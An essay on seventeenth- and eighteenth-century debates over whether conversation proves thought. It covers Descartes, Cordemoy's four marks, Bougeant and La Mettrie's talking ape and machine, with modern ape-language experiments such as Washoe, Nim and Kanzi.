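More supported his point with the example of infants, who cry, laugh and get angry but do not speak for at least some months. He trusted that Descartes did not doubt that they had thinking souls.

In his answer of 15 April 1649, Descartes says that he would not credit infants with minds if he did not see that they have the same nature as adults, whereas animals never develop far enough to show any certain sign of thought. Newman suggested much the same reply on his behalf. The reply is sensible, but it weakens the low standard of the *Discourse*, by which anything that had the right organs but could not converse had no reason. An infant has the organs and cannot converse, so Descartes now has to say that an individual's inability to converse counts against it only if the rest of its kind cannot converse either.

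He also has to decide which kind an individual belongs to. Someone who, like Montaigne, thinks that people and animals share one nature could class the dog with the speakers, just as Descartes classes the infant with them. Montaigne says that one man may differ from another more than a man differs from a beast. Descartes replies, in his letter to Newcastle, that even the most imperfect human being uses signs to express thoughts, while the most perfect animal never has. But infants are an exception to that as well, and he can account for them only by assuming that the boundary between human beings and animals is the one that matters.

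Deaf people give Descartes better support. Montaigne had used them to show that communication does not need a voice, and had then argued that animals communicate by gesture. Descartes agreed that a voice is unnecessary, but concluded that the lack of a suitable tongue or throat cannot explain why animals fail to converse. He wrote in 1637 that people born deaf are at least as badly equipped for speech as animals are, yet usually invent signs to make themselves understood. He added that magpies can pronounce words but still cannot make their thoughts known.

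This argument answers anyone who says that animals don't speak because they lack the organs for it, but it does not show that every thinking creature would invent signs. Deaf people may invent them because of some human ability that other thinking creatures lack. Descartes also wrote only that deaf people *usually* invent signs. He would presumably not have concluded that a deaf person who had invented none was a machine, and he would have had to defend that person the same way he defended infants.

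More gave his own examples of signs without words, asking whether dogs do not nod with their tails as we do with our heads. He added that they beg at table with short barks and sometimes touch their master's elbow with a paw, as respectfully as they can, to remind him that he has forgotten them. Descartes answered that tail-wagging merely accompanies a passion and is quite different from speech. He did not mention the paw, which is the better example because the dog seems to choose a gentle way to get a particular person's attention. He could have attributed it to the hope of food, as he had the magpie's greeting, and again there would have been no obvious way to refute him.

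### A language we do not understand

Pierre Gassendi, a French priest and philosopher, had raised another objection in 1641 in his comments on Descartes' *Meditations*. He wrote that animals do not use human speech because they are not human, but that they have their own speech and use it as we use ours. He thought it unfair to demand human words from them and ignore their own language. His argument rests on the same idea as Montaigne's remark about the Basques.

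If Gassendi is right, animals may talk among themselves in a language we don't understand. Descartes had already rejected this idea in the *Discourse*, and he gave Newcastle a short reply to it. He argued that dogs and some other animals show us what they feel, so if they had thoughts, we would learn of those too.

This reply is weak because passions are much easier to recognise than thoughts. A Frenchman who knows no Basque can still see that a Basque is angry, because angry people look and sound much the same everywhere. But if the Basque tells him about a cousin's boundary wall, the Frenchman will hear only noise. Similarly, we could recognise the anger in an animal's growl without understanding any thoughts it expressed.

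Descartes could have given a better answer. A Basque who settled among the French would soon point and mime, and after a year or two he would speak some French. Dogs have lived in our houses for thousands of years and have good reason to make themselves understood, but they have done nothing similar. Gassendi's objection shows that we might hear an animal language without recognising it, but it does not explain why animals that live with us and want things from us have never helped us learn it.

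### Oysters and devils

Descartes also had a reason for denying thought to animals that did not depend on how they behave. In the letter to Newcastle, he considers the suggestion that, since animals' organs are not very different from ours, they might have some thought like ours but much less perfect. He replies that they would then have immortal souls, and that there is no reason to believe this of some animals without believing it of all. He thinks oysters and sponges are too imperfect for this to be credible.

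This is a poor argument even if one accepts that whatever thinks is immortal. The suggestion that animals think rests on the likeness of their organs to ours, and an oyster's organs are not much like ours, so a person could credit dogs with thought without crediting oysters. More saw no need to exclude any animal. He would rather grant animals immortal souls, as Pythagoras and Plato had, than regard them as machines, and he suggested that the souls of gnats and worms might be a kind of dust in the life of the world. He admitted that this was easier to state than to demonstrate.

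In 1739 the French Jesuit Guillaume-Hyacinthe Bougeant made a joke of the problem in *Amusement philosophique sur le langage des bestes*, published in Paris. The book sold very well but got him into trouble. A London translation, *A philosophical amusement upon the language of beasts*, appeared the same year with a note after the title that its author was "now confined at La Fleche on account of this work". Descartes had gone to school at the Jesuit college in La Flèche. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science describes a complaint to the Inquisition in New Spain, the Spanish colony centred on Mexico, about someone's possession of a Spanish translation.

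Bougeant says that when his dog runs to him, trembles at a scolding and obeys a command, he cannot help believing that it knows and feels something, whatever philosophers tell him. If Descartes were right, loving a dog would be as foolish as loving a watch and supposing that it struck twelve out of tenderness. He concludes that animals must have minds. To avoid sending animals to heaven, he proposes that their minds belong to devils, who are already immortal and damned. A lady in the book objects that she could no longer bear her parrot if she thought it was a little devil.

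Bougeant's devils solve Descartes' problem about souls, though readers did not have to take them seriously. His appeal to the dog is serious, but Descartes had already answered it when he told More that the belief that animals think is a habit formed in childhood. Bougeant shows how hard that habit is to break, but he does not show that the belief is true.

### Whether Bougeant gave the game away

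Bougeant claims that animals speak and understand one another as well as we do, and sometimes better. They respond to signals, show their feelings by outward signs and cooperate. The American linguist Noam Chomsky discusses Bougeant's book in *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966), which Superphysics' *La Mettrie and Bougeant* paraphrases. Chomsky calls it one of the very few explicit attempts to refute the Cartesian view that human and animal language differ fundamentally, but argues that Bougeant reaffirms that view.

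Chomsky cites passages that damage Bougeant's case for animal language. In them, Bougeant says that animals can express only their feelings. They have names for the passions they feel, but they cannot compose phrases as we do. They have no abstract ideas and no curiosity about the things around them, because nature has given them only the knowledge they need to survive and reproduce.

Bougeant concedes a great deal to Descartes. In the letter to Newcastle, Descartes required signs that do not express a passion, and Bougeant says that animals have only signs that do. In 1637 Descartes had also required a speaker to arrange words in various ways, and Bougeant denies that animals can combine them. By either definition, Bougeant's animals do not speak. He uses "speak" to mean expressing passions, which Descartes never denied that animals could do.

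But Descartes also wanted to show that animals do not think, and Bougeant does not concede that. Bougeant credits animals with direct knowledge of the material things that strike their senses, and for Descartes all knowledge belongs to a mind. According to Superphysics, Chomsky concludes that animal language, as Bougeant describes it, stays within the limits of what Descartes and his followers could explain mechanically. Even if Chomsky is right, Bougeant could accept that a machine might produce the same cries and still believe that his dog was not a machine.

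Bougeant's account also suggests how a creature could think and yet fail the language test. An animal might know where its food is, recognise its enemies, and have no thoughts on any other subject. It would then talk only about its needs. Descartes assumed that any mind that could think at all could think, and therefore talk, about everything. Bougeant describes a much narrower mind, and *p* would be high for a species that had one. His only evidence that such minds exist is the behaviour of his dog, which Descartes believed he could explain without them.

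## Cordemoy's question whether other people think, 1668

Descartes took it for granted that people have souls, and used speech to tell them from machines and animals. Géraud de Cordemoy, a Paris lawyer and follower of Descartes, used it to ask whether other people have souls at all. In his *Discours physique de la parole* (1668), translated into English as *A Philosophical Discourse Concerning Speech, Conformable to the Cartesian Principles*, he writes as if he had never been assured that anyone but himself existed. He sees bodies like his own and is strongly inclined to believe that they have souls, but he wants to know whether he has good reason to.

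Gideon Manning (2012), in *Descartes, Other Minds and Impossible Human Bodies*, thinks Cordemoy's book was probably the first devoted to scepticism about other minds. Manning argues that the doubt requires believing both that a human body could live and work fully without a mind and that each of us knows only our own mind directly. Cordemoy held both ideas, but Manning argues that Descartes lacked the first because he thought nature never produces a human body without a mind. The soulless statue of the *Treatise on Man* is consistent with this, since Descartes only supposes that God makes it. According to Manning, this is why Descartes could answer More's question about infants by appealing to their nature.

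### What a body can do alone

Cordemoy's rule is that he must believe other bodies have no souls if they do only what he has found his own body can do without help from his soul. This goes too far, since he would be entitled only to leave the question open. But the rule explains why he begins by listing everything he thinks organs can do.

Cordemoy thinks bodily organs alone could explain eating, sleeping, walking and running from danger. He hesitates over people who leave food and shelter and go resolutely to their deaths, because organs built to preserve a body should not make it do that. Their behavior resembles his own experience of a will that often opposes what his body is inclined to do. But moths also go to their deaths by flying into candles, so he looks to speech for firmer evidence.

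Cordemoy argues that most of the sounds people make need no soul. Rocks echo whole words as a wall sends back a ball. A machine could pronounce words by forcing air through pipes, but he thinks the pipes would open in a fixed order, so the same words would always follow the first. In living bodies, he says, nerves connect the ear to the throat. A sound shakes the brain and sends spirits to the muscles that can reproduce it, and repetition makes their path easier. He uses this mechanism to explain how birds learn tunes or words. If a bird gets food only when someone is talking, the sight of food will later make it repeat what it heard.

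Cordemoy also has an explanation for a bird that hears a trumpet, falls silent for days and then reproduces the sound. Montaigne thought that such a magpie had been practising in her head. Cordemoy supposes that the blast wiped out the other impressions in the bird's brain, and that the passages to its throat took longer to adjust. He offers no evidence, but this could explain the silence without practice.

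Cordemoy concludes that pronouncing words does not prove that a being thinks. He says a parrot imitates people less well than an echo does, because an echo repeats what someone has just said. For him, speaking means uttering different words that suit the ones we have heard. Like Descartes, he does not count smiles and cries as evidence of thought.

### The four marks

Cordemoy then describes what would convince him that another body has thoughts:

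- It makes signs that have nothing to do with the state of its body or with its preservation.
- Its signs agree with those he has used to express his own thoughts.
- Its signs give him ideas he did not have before, related to what he already had in mind.
- There is a connected sequence between its signs and his.

Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, quotes the first mark with "conversation" where the translation has "conservation", meaning survival. With that change, the speaker's signs would have to be unrelated to the conversation, which would be poor evidence of thought.

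Suppose a traveller asks a man on a riverbank whether the ferry is running. The man says no, because the ferryman's daughter is getting married, but adds that the miller has a boat. The traveller replies that he and the miller have quarrelled. The man then suggests that the traveller send his boy instead, and not let the boy say whose boy he is.

The man is neither hungry nor frightened, and the wedding does not affect his body, so his remarks have the first mark. He uses "ferry" and "miller" as the traveller does, which is the agreement Cordemoy wants. He also gives the traveller two new ideas, the wedding and the miller's boat, both about the crossing the traveller already had in mind. Finally, his advice about the boy makes sense only as a reply to what the traveller just said about the quarrel. An engine that always followed "the miller has a boat" with the same words could have given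 this advice only by luck.

### Agreements and lies

Cordemoy also points out that he can agree with someone to change what a sign means, so that only people who know of the agreement understand it. The traveller and his boy might agree that "rain" will mean the miller. If the boy then says "It looks like rain" when the miller appears under a clear sky, he goes against everything he had learnt about the word. Descartes' dog needed repetition to learn to fear a violin, but the boy can learn the new meaning from one sentence. Cordemoy thinks that nobody could make such an agreement without reason and thoughts.

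The Cartesians also drew an argument about animals from this dependence on agreement. Geneviève Rodis-Lewis (1966), in *Langage humain et signes naturels dans le cartésianisme*, quotes Louis de La Forge, who argued in 1666 that if animals' cries were words like ours, they should vary by region, as human languages do.

Cordemoy draws evidence about young children from how they learn language, which Descartes did not do in his answer to More. A child hears people say many things about a horse and works out which word is its name. The child then learns words for the horse's qualities, such as "naughty", and later words for its actions. Cordemoy thinks this takes so much discernment that children must have complete reason from birth. But his evidence begins only when a child starts to learn words, so it is weak evidence about newborns.

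Cordemoy treats lies as a further sign of thought. He says he has sometimes found that another person meant to deceive him, after many exchanges in which the two seemed to understand each other. He thinks that in a body without a soul, the face and voice would simply follow the state of the organs. Rodis-Lewis reads him as saying that lying reveals the mind's freedom.

Suppose the ferry is running after all, and the man on the riverbank is the miller's brother, hoping to earn the family a fare. He has invented a wedding to change what the traveller believes, which is good evidence that he thinks. But the lie also serves his needs, so the first mark, read strictly, would exclude it. The mark is better read as excluding only signs that a body's needs could produce by themselves. Even then, not every deception is evidence of thought. A plover drags a healthy wing as if it were hurt to lead a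 fox from her nest, and a Cartesian would say that her organs make her do it. The brother's lie is better evidence because he can make up more details if the traveller asks about the wedding.

### Analogy or explanation

Cordemoy often seems to argue from analogy. He says other people use the words he would use to express his own thoughts, and he concludes that a soul does in them what his soul does in him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes a well-known version of this argument by John Stuart Mill. Mill argues from the fact that other people have bodies like his and show the outward signs that feelings cause in him.

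Gareth Matthews (1998) discusses a paper in which Norman Malcolm distinguished two versions of the argument that other people think. The classical version is based on the likeness between their bodies and mine. In H. H. Price's version, I compare my own language with the noises and signs that others produce. Cordemoy is closer to Price, since the likeness between bodies only inclines him to believe that other people think.

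Both versions start from a single case, oneself, and risk assuming that similar effects have similar causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alec Hyslop, who defends the argument from analogy, warns against this assumption because someone else's behaviour may have a purely physical cause. Descartes had made much the same objection to Montaigne's claims about animals. Cordemoy saw the danger too. He says that thoughts accompany most of his bodily movements, although his body could have made them without thought. So the fact that thoughts accompany his speech does not show that speech requires thought.

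His argument therefore depends on the survey of what organs can do. He thinks organs can explain echoes, parrots and cries but not conversation, and the only other cause he knows that could explain it is a soul like his. This is an inference to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a modern version by Robert Pargetter, who compares belief in other minds to a scientist's belief in electrons. Andrew Melnyk replies that behaviour is not enough evidence without what we know from our own case. Cordemoy uses both kinds of evidence, since his own case gives him the idea of a soul and the survey is meant to rule out organs as the cause of conversation.

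Cordemoy says that if other people use speech as he does in every experiment he can make, he will have "infallible reason" to believe that they have souls, and he reports many thousands of such trials. So many successes make luck a very unlikely explanation, but they do not rule out some other cause that would produce suitable replies every time.

Pargetter considers one such cause, that God might be working other people like puppets, and dismisses it as implausible. Cordemoy could not dismiss it so easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Géraud de Cordemoy* describes him as one of the first Cartesians to argue for occasionalism, the view that God is the only true cause. On this view, when a person decides to speak, the soul only wills it and God moves the tongue. If Cordemoy is right, God already produces every word he hears, and he has to show that God does so because another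 soul has willed it. He might have argued that God would not deceive him about this, but when he says in the book that God cannot lie, he does so only to persuade people to tell the truth.

### An endless variety of words

In 1660, eight years before Cordemoy raised his question, Arnauld and Lancelot marvelled in *Grammaire générale et raisonnée de Port-Royal* that people can make an endless variety of words out of twenty-five or thirty sounds, and that these words reveal our thoughts to others despite being nothing like them. The book is named after the monastery near Paris where the two men worked. The University at Buffalo's *Port Royal Grammar* describes it as heavily influenced by Descartes.

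Cordemoy also makes both observations. He says that five vowels, articulated and combined in different ways, form every word, and that nothing resembles our thoughts less than the signs we use for them. But Arnauld and Lancelot, who do not ask whether other people think, use the observation to explain why a grammarian has to study thought, since we cannot understand the different kinds of words without understanding what they express.

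Endless variety in speech would not be enough to show Cordemoy that other people think. Twenty-five sounds can form 25^5, or 9,765,625, different strings of five, and a simple set of wheels could produce them all in turn. Choosing the string that suits what someone has just said is much harder, so a connected exchange between two speakers is better evidence of thought than the novelty of their words.

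### Who arranged the words?

Near the end of the book, however, Cordemoy writes that our only reason to believe a speaker thinks is that he gives us new thoughts. Neither the air that strikes our ears nor anything else that reaches our bodies, he writes, is the speaker's thought.

A note could do this just as well. If the traveller finds a sheet of paper at the landing that reads "No ferry today, try the miller", he learns something new and useful. Cordemoy counts writing as a kind of speech, so the traveller could reasonably infer that someone had thought of the message, but he would not conclude that the paper had a soul. Likewise, if someone had taught a parrot to say "No ferry today", the thought would be the teacher's.

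But neither the note nor the parrot can respond when the traveller mentions his quarrel with the miller, and the person who prepared the message may not have known about it. If suitable replies keep coming, the best explanation within Cordemoy's scheme is that whoever chooses the words can hear the traveller now. That may not be the person who seems to be speaking. In *Don Quixote*, a hidden man hears the questions and answers for the bronze head. Cordemoy also accepts reports that spirits have borrowed bodies and formed human voices to give people important messages, so a borrowed body could have all four marks without a soul of its own.

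He also thinks that new ideas can reveal spirits without bodies. When he cannot trace a thought to himself or to another person, he concludes that some other spirit, such as an angel, has inspired it. But he may not know where all his own thoughts come from. If so, having a new idea while someone is talking is also weaker evidence that the speaker thinks.

A clock raises a different problem, because it can show the traveller that it is twenty past four, which is new to him and useful. The clockmaker never had this thought and may have been dead for years. So an arrangement of parts can produce a new and relevant idea that nobody had first. The clock still fails Cordemoy's test, because its hands show only the state of its own wheels and it does not respond to what anyone says. But if a machine can produce a new idea, the argument depends on whether one could also keep up a conversation.

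Cordemoy thinks his talking engine could not rearrange its words, because its pipes open in a fixed order. The animals he describes in the same book are less limited. He says an animal's small brain could not hold enough springs to suit every object it might meet, which is close to Descartes' argument about the number of dispositions a machine would need. But he does not conclude that animals need souls, because he thinks their brains are soft enough to take new impressions and firm enough to keep them, so they can learn responses they did not have at birth. A machine built like this would not have to keep its words in one order, but Cordemoy does not consider how much it might learn from listening to people talk.

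## La Mettrie's ape and the mechanical man, 1747

Julien Offray de La Mettrie (1709–1751), a French physician and former army doctor, agreed with Descartes that animals are machines. In *L'Homme machine*, which he published in Leiden at the end of 1747, he argued that human beings are machines too. He answered the claim that no machine could converse by arguing that an ape might learn to talk if it had a good enough teacher, and that a good enough craftsman might build a talking man.

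The 1912 French-English edition of La Mettrie's *Man a Machine* includes a eulogy by Frederick the Great of Prussia, who gave him refuge. According to Frederick, La Mettrie caught a violent fever on campaign and, while ill, came to believe that thought results from the way the body is organised, and that when the body's springs go wrong, so does what metaphysicians call the soul.

La Mettrie praises Descartes as the first to prove that animals are pure machines, and treats the doctrine of a separate soul as Descartes' ruse to get this past the theologians. The first reply depends on the premise that animals are machines. If an ape is a machine, and lessons put nothing immaterial into it, then an ape that learned to converse would be a conversing machine. Without that premise, a talking ape would be no objection to the language test, because Descartes could conclude that the ape had passed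 and therefore had a rational soul.

### An ape at Amman's school

The teacher La Mettrie had in mind was Johann Conrad Amman, a Swiss physician who practised in Amsterdam and taught people born deaf to speak. His pupils watched his lips, tongue and larynx while he talked, and imitated the movements until they could articulate syllables and then words. Arnaud (2022), in *Speaking Machines, the Trial of Articulation, and Deaf Education in Modern France*, quotes La Mettrie's description of what the pupils felt. As they repeated a word, a trembling reached them through the Eustachian tube, which joins the throat to the ear, and told them whether the air leaving their throats carried a sound. Their voices were harsh at first and softened with practice.

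La Mettrie said he would choose a large ape, neither too young nor too old, that had an intelligent face and had shown its intelligence in small tasks. He thought it would have an advantage over Amman's deaf pupils because it could already hear. It also understood the signs people made to it, and he was sure it would beat the pupils at any other game. If it learned to pronounce words, he thought, it would then learn a language and become "a little gentleman".

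La Mettrie saw only one obstacle, a defect in the ape's speech organs that training might remedy. He thought this defect explained why the ape cannot learn to speak or sing, although it shows more intelligence than some animals that can. This is a reasonable reply to Descartes, who had argued that animals are not silent because they lack the organs for speech, since magpies can pronounce words and still do not converse. Conversation may require both a suitable throat and a good brain. If magpies lack the brain and apes lack only the throat, the magpies' failure to converse is no evidence about why apes are silent.

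Gunderson (1964), in *Descartes, La Mettrie, Language, And Machines*, doubts that La Mettrie saw how his explanation bore on Descartes' argument. Descartes needed to assume that animals' vocal organs are much like ours. Otherwise a physical difference could explain why we talk and they do not, without appeal to anything beyond mechanism. La Mettrie denied that assumption, but Gunderson thinks he never realised that Descartes had made it.

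La Mettrie also overlooked Descartes' other argument about organs, which is that deaf people who cannot speak usually invent signs. Apes have hands, so a bad throat would not stop them from signing. If they understand signs as well as La Mettrie says, he needs to explain why they do not make more of their own.

La Mettrie retold a story about a talking parrot, which the English diplomat Sir William Temple had reported and the philosopher John Locke had repeated. The parrot, in Brazil, supposedly told Prince Maurice of Nassau where it came from, who owned it and that it looked after the chickens. In La Mettrie's French, the bird replied *à propos* and kept up a *conversation suivie*, or connected conversation. As Gunderson notes, such conversation is much closer than mimicry to what La Mettrie hoped for from the ape.

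If the story were true, the parrot would have done much of what Descartes thought impossible for an animal. But the prince relied on interpreters, and Temple heard the story from him many years later. La Mettrie exaggerates when he says Locke had no difficulty believing it. Locke used the story to argue that a rational parrot would still be a parrot and not a man, an argument that does not require the story to be true.

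La Mettrie's remaining argument is that nature had already surprised people. Abraham Trembley had discovered that a freshwater polyp could reproduce by being cut into pieces, and Amman would have sounded mad if he had announced his results before achieving them. La Mettrie challenges anyone to name a conclusive experiment showing that the ape's education is impossible. Nobody could, but plenty of schemes that sound mad fail, so these two successes are little reason to expect that an ape could be educated.

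### Signs that make a mind

Descartes treated speech as evidence of thoughts that a speaker already has, but La Mettrie believed that people owe most of their thinking to words and other signs. He says that before language, humans had less instinct than other animals and expressed their needs much as a dog asks for food or a walk. Bougeant thought animals had a language of their own, while La Mettrie was more interested in what human language could do for them.

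La Mettrie illustrates this with a child holding some bits of straw or wood. The child sees them only vaguely and cannot count them. If someone puts a little flag on one and calls it 1, then flags another and calls it 2, the child can begin to count and will eventually learn all of arithmetic. In the brain, words and the images of things become so closely linked that we rarely imagine a thing without its name. Once the brain has signs for the differences between things, it necessarily compares them.

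According to Arnaud, La Mettrie saw the deaf pupils' experience as a model of how everyone gets ideas. He thought that feeling and repeating a sound while learning what it stands for fixes both in the brain, so learning to speak is also learning to think. He therefore says that Amman gave his pupils ideas, intelligence and "in a word, a soul" that they would otherwise never have had.

If La Mettrie is right, conversation is still good evidence of thought, because a creature that converses has acquired thoughts by learning to talk. But an ape may be silent only because no one has taught it. Sankey raises the dilemma of whether apes that learn a language already had minds or acquired them by learning it. La Mettrie is closer to the second view, though he allowed that untaught animals have feelings and some intelligence. He describes a dog that bit its master and then seemed ashamed.

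La Mettrie's argument is weakest on the origin of signs. Cordemoy thought that even learning words from others takes considerable discernment, and whoever invented the first word had nobody to learn from. La Mettrie admits that he does not know who spoke first. He guesses that the most gifted people, struck by new sights and sounds, expressed their surprise in gestures and then in natural cries, and taught the others. He compares them to a deaf man in Chartres who, according to La Mettrie, first heard church bells at forty.

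This may explain why someone would cry out at a bell, but not how the cry became a word for the bell that people could use when no bell was ringing. To use it that way, a person apparently needs some of the thought that words are supposed to supply. La Mettrie does say that small beginnings grew little by little, and his theory is more believable if a little thought made a few signs possible, and those signs made more thought possible. But then signs are not the source of all thought.

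Pierre Desloges, a deaf bookbinder, raised a different difficulty in 1779. He had lost his hearing to smallpox at seven and learned to sign at twenty-seven from a deaf Italian servant. Arnaud quotes his warning that teachers who suppress signs can turn deaf pupils into nothing but "speaking machines". Desloges argued that deaf people already had a language, that using it trained them to observe and analyse, and that hours of pronunciation drill would take time away from understanding.

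Desloges' experience is strong evidence that people don't need to move their throats to think. It isn't evidence against the broader idea that they need signs of some kind, since he had plenty of signs and had also spoken as a child. His warning also applies to the ape. Even if Amman's method taught it to pronounce words, it might converse no better than a magpie.

### Viki's four words

In 1947 two American psychologists, Keith and Catherine Hayes, began something close to a fair test of La Mettrie's plan. They took a newborn chimpanzee, Viki, into their home and brought her up like a child. They rewarded her with food for making a sound on demand, then held her lips in the right position while she made it, and gradually stopped helping. The method resembled Amman's, except that they moved her lips for her. After more than six years she could say about four words, "mama", "papa", "cup" and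 "up", in a hoarse whisper.

Viki's speech organs may have been at fault, which was La Mettrie's explanation for why apes don't speak. In 1969 Philip Lieberman and colleagues supported this kind of explanation when they used a cast of a dead rhesus monkey's vocal tract to calculate that the tract could produce only a small range of vowels.

But a dead animal's throat does not show how far a living one can move. For *Monkey Vocal Tracts Are Speech-Ready* (2016), Tecumseh Fitch and colleagues took X-ray video of living macaques as they called, ate and made faces. They traced about a hundred shapes of the vocal tract and calculated the sound each would produce. The range was much wider than Lieberman's and included five vowels that human listeners could tell apart, roughly those of "bit", "bet", "bat", "but" and "bought". The researchers concluded that monkeys have a vocal tract capable of speech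 but lack the brain to control it.

Macaques are not apes, so this is only indirect evidence about Viki. But if a monkey's throat is good enough for speech, a chimpanzee's probably is too, and the main obstacle is in the brain. La Mettrie was therefore probably wrong to blame the speech organs and to expect that exercising them would be enough to teach an ape to talk.

La Mettrie's materialism does not depend on that mistake, because the brain is also an organ. *Man a Machine* says that the human brain is the largest and most folded of any animal's, followed by the monkey's. It adds that a tiny fibre, too fine for any anatomist to find, could have made idiots of Erasmus and Fontenelle, two famous men of letters. La Mettrie could have explained apes' lack of speech by a similarly tiny difference in the brain, but he would then have had to give up much of his confidence in Amman.

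### Washoe, Nim and Kanzi

Researchers could avoid the problem of the voice by teaching apes to use their hands. According to a letter in The New York Review of Books, gesture is normal for both apes and people, but apes do not learn to speak even when raised with children. Teaching them gestures gave apes a better chance to show whether they could converse, and also tested Descartes' claim that "other signs" would serve as well as words.

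Allen and Beatrix Gardner, psychologists in Nevada, began in the 1960s with a young chimpanzee called Washoe. They raised her as if she were a deaf child and used only American Sign Language around her. According to Sankey, they counted a sign as reliable only if three different people saw her use it on fifteen consecutive days. In one test, an experimenter showed Washoe an object, and she signed its name to a second experimenter, who could not see the object and so could not unintentionally give her the answer. By the age of five she had 132 reliable signs.

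Washoe later adopted an infant, Loulis, and the humans limited their signing in front of him. He learned signs from her, and she sometimes moulded his hands into the right shape. Signing could therefore pass from one ape to another without a human teacher, but only because people had taught Washoe.

None of this establishes that Washoe could combine signs as people do. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, studied that question from 1973 to 1977 with a chimpanzee called Nim. Nim learned 125 signs, and in one two-year period observers recorded more than 20,000 sequences of several signs. These at first looked like simple sentences, but Nim's utterances did not get longer as his vocabulary grew, and they averaged between 1.1 and 1.6 signs. The longest had sixteen signs but used only five different ones: "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you".

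In videotapes of Nim's conversations, only about 10 per cent of his signing was spontaneous. The rest followed something a teacher had signed, and almost 40 per cent of that copied the teacher wholly or in part. About half the time, Nim began signing before the teacher had finished. Terrace also looked at film of Washoe and concluded that she copied as much as Nim did.

Sankey's figures do not support his description of the great majority of Nim's signing as repetition. If 90 in every 100 utterances followed a teacher's and 40 per cent of those were copies, then about 36 were copies and 54 followed a teacher's signing without copying it. The figures do not show how many of these 54 responded to what the teacher meant, which we would want to know for the language test. Nim's habit of interrupting suggests that he often did not wait to understand the teacher.

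Sue Savage-Rumbaugh had more encouraging results with Kanzi, a bonobo, using a keyboard of symbols that do not look like what they stand for. She had spent two years trying to teach the symbols to his adoptive mother, Matata, who learned only six. Kanzi had watched the lessons, and on his first morning without Matata he pressed the keys for "apple" and "chase", picked up an apple, looked at Savage-Rumbaugh and ran off for her to chase him. In tests while he was still young, he understood 150 spoken words.

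*Language Comprehension in Ape and Child* (Savage-Rumbaugh et al., 1993) reports a later test in which Kanzi was given 660 spoken requests, many of them unusual, such as to put one object in another. He carried out about 72 per cent correctly, slightly more than a two-year-old girl who took the same test. Many of the requests were new to him, so he could not have learned each response separately, the way Descartes' dog learned to run from a violin. He must have understood familiar words in new combinations.

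Even so, obeying a request is a small part of conversation. Kanzi mostly used the keyboard to ask for food and activities, which Descartes would have treated as expressions of passion. No ape has come near replying to whatever people say, so none has become the little gentleman La Mettrie predicted. But the results also fit poorly with Descartes' view. He held that even a little reason is enough for speech and that animals have none, so he could not accept that an animal had learned part of a language by reasoning. He would have had to explain Kanzi's abilities by training and passion alone, although nobody had been training Kanzi when he learned his first symbols. La Mettrie expected only differences of degree between apes and people, so he could easily accept an ape with some language.

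### Another Prometheus

The second reply started from machines that La Mettrie's readers could have paid to see. In February 1738 Jacques Vaucanson exhibited his mechanical flute player in Paris. Riskin explains that falling weights drove two sets of gears. One set worked bellows that supplied air at three pressures, and the other turned a cylinder with raised cams, which moved levers controlling the fingers, lips, tongue and windpipe. The machine could play twelve tunes on a real flute, and visitors could reportedly bring their own for it to use.

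The following winter Vaucanson added a figure that played a pipe and drum, and a duck that appeared to eat and digest grain. Later investigators concluded that the duck's droppings were inside it before the show.

La Mettrie says that the flute player took more skill than the duck, and that a talking man, *un Parleur*, would take more still. He thinks people can no longer regard such a machine as impossible, especially in the hands of "another Prometheus", the Titan in Greek myth who made people out of clay. He similarly compares the ape to an ordinary watch and the human to Christiaan Huygens' planetary clock, which needed more wheels and springs because it displayed more. Arnaud writes that La Mettrie considered the question of a speaking machine solved, but La Mettrie's wording is more cautious.

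The argument depends on what the talking man is supposed to do. If it only recited speeches, as Vaucanson's flute player performed tunes, Descartes would have no objection. To pass the language test, its words would have to depend on the meaning of what people said to it, but the flute player's cylinder turned the same way whatever the audience said.

More skill of the same kind would not be enough. A cylinder holding a five-second reply to each of a trillion remarks would take almost 160,000 years to turn once. The machine would also need a way to recognise each remark and find its place on the cylinder, and nothing in the flute player does that.

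When Vaucanson built his mechanical piper, he expected each note to need a single air pressure, but found that the pressure depended on the note before. A D needed more pressure after an E than after a C, so he had to provide twice as many pressures as there were notes. A talking machine would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the right reply also depends on what came before, and people can say far more things than a three-holed pipe can play.

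The planetary clock is a more promising comparison. Like Pascal's adding machine, it needs only a modest number of wheels to give results its maker never thought about, such as the positions of the planets on a distant date. La Mettrie could have used this against Descartes' claim that every particular action needs its own disposition of organs. Instead he used the clock to argue that harder tasks need more wheels, which Descartes would have accepted. The clock also does not respond to anything people say.

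La Mettrie has even less to say about the action test. Gunderson complains that Montaigne, in arguing that animals think, in effect credits each animal with the skills of all the others, so the fox gets credit for the spider's weaving. The same complaint applies to anyone who uses Vaucanson's machines to answer Descartes. Neither the flute player nor the duck could do what the other did, whereas the action test requires one machine to cope with all the situations of life.

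La Mettrie comes nearest to an answer when he claims that a well-constructed animal could predict an eclipse if it had studied astronomy, or a patient's recovery if it had studied medicine. He is at least describing one organism that learns different things, as the ape would at Amman's school. But he had no such animal, and he does not explain what in its construction would let it move from one subject to another.

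### A reply without a mechanism

Chomsky makes a broader objection in *Cartesian Linguistics*. In Superphysics' paraphrase, La Mettrie credits human abilities to a more complex organisation of the body but makes no serious attempt to show how that could work. Descartes and Cordemoy did try to explain in mechanical terms what animals and human bodies do, but La Mettrie offered no comparable explanation of the ability to say something new and suitable.

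La Mettrie suggested that the brain's fibres vibrate like violin strings and repeat the words that strike them. He also suggested that judgement, reason and memory are all forms of imagination, which works on images that the eyes project onto a kind of screen in the brain, like a magic lantern.

La Mettrie's account might explain why hearing a word brings a picture to mind or makes an animal repeat it. Suppose a visitor asks the ape whether it has a brother. The word makes the right string in its brain vibrate, and a brother's face appears on the screen of its imagination. But the account doesn't explain why the ape would then say "No, only a sister", or ask why the visitor wants to know.

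Elie Luzac, who published *L'Homme machine* and then wrote against it, raised a similar doubt. The notes to the 1912 edition quote him asking how the imagination could draw a long chain of consequences if thought depended only on organisation. La Mettrie says a trained imagination compares its ideas and discovers new relations between them. This is a fair description of thinking, but it leaves out which parts of a machine could do it and how. He admits elsewhere that he connects thought with matter without being able to see the links.

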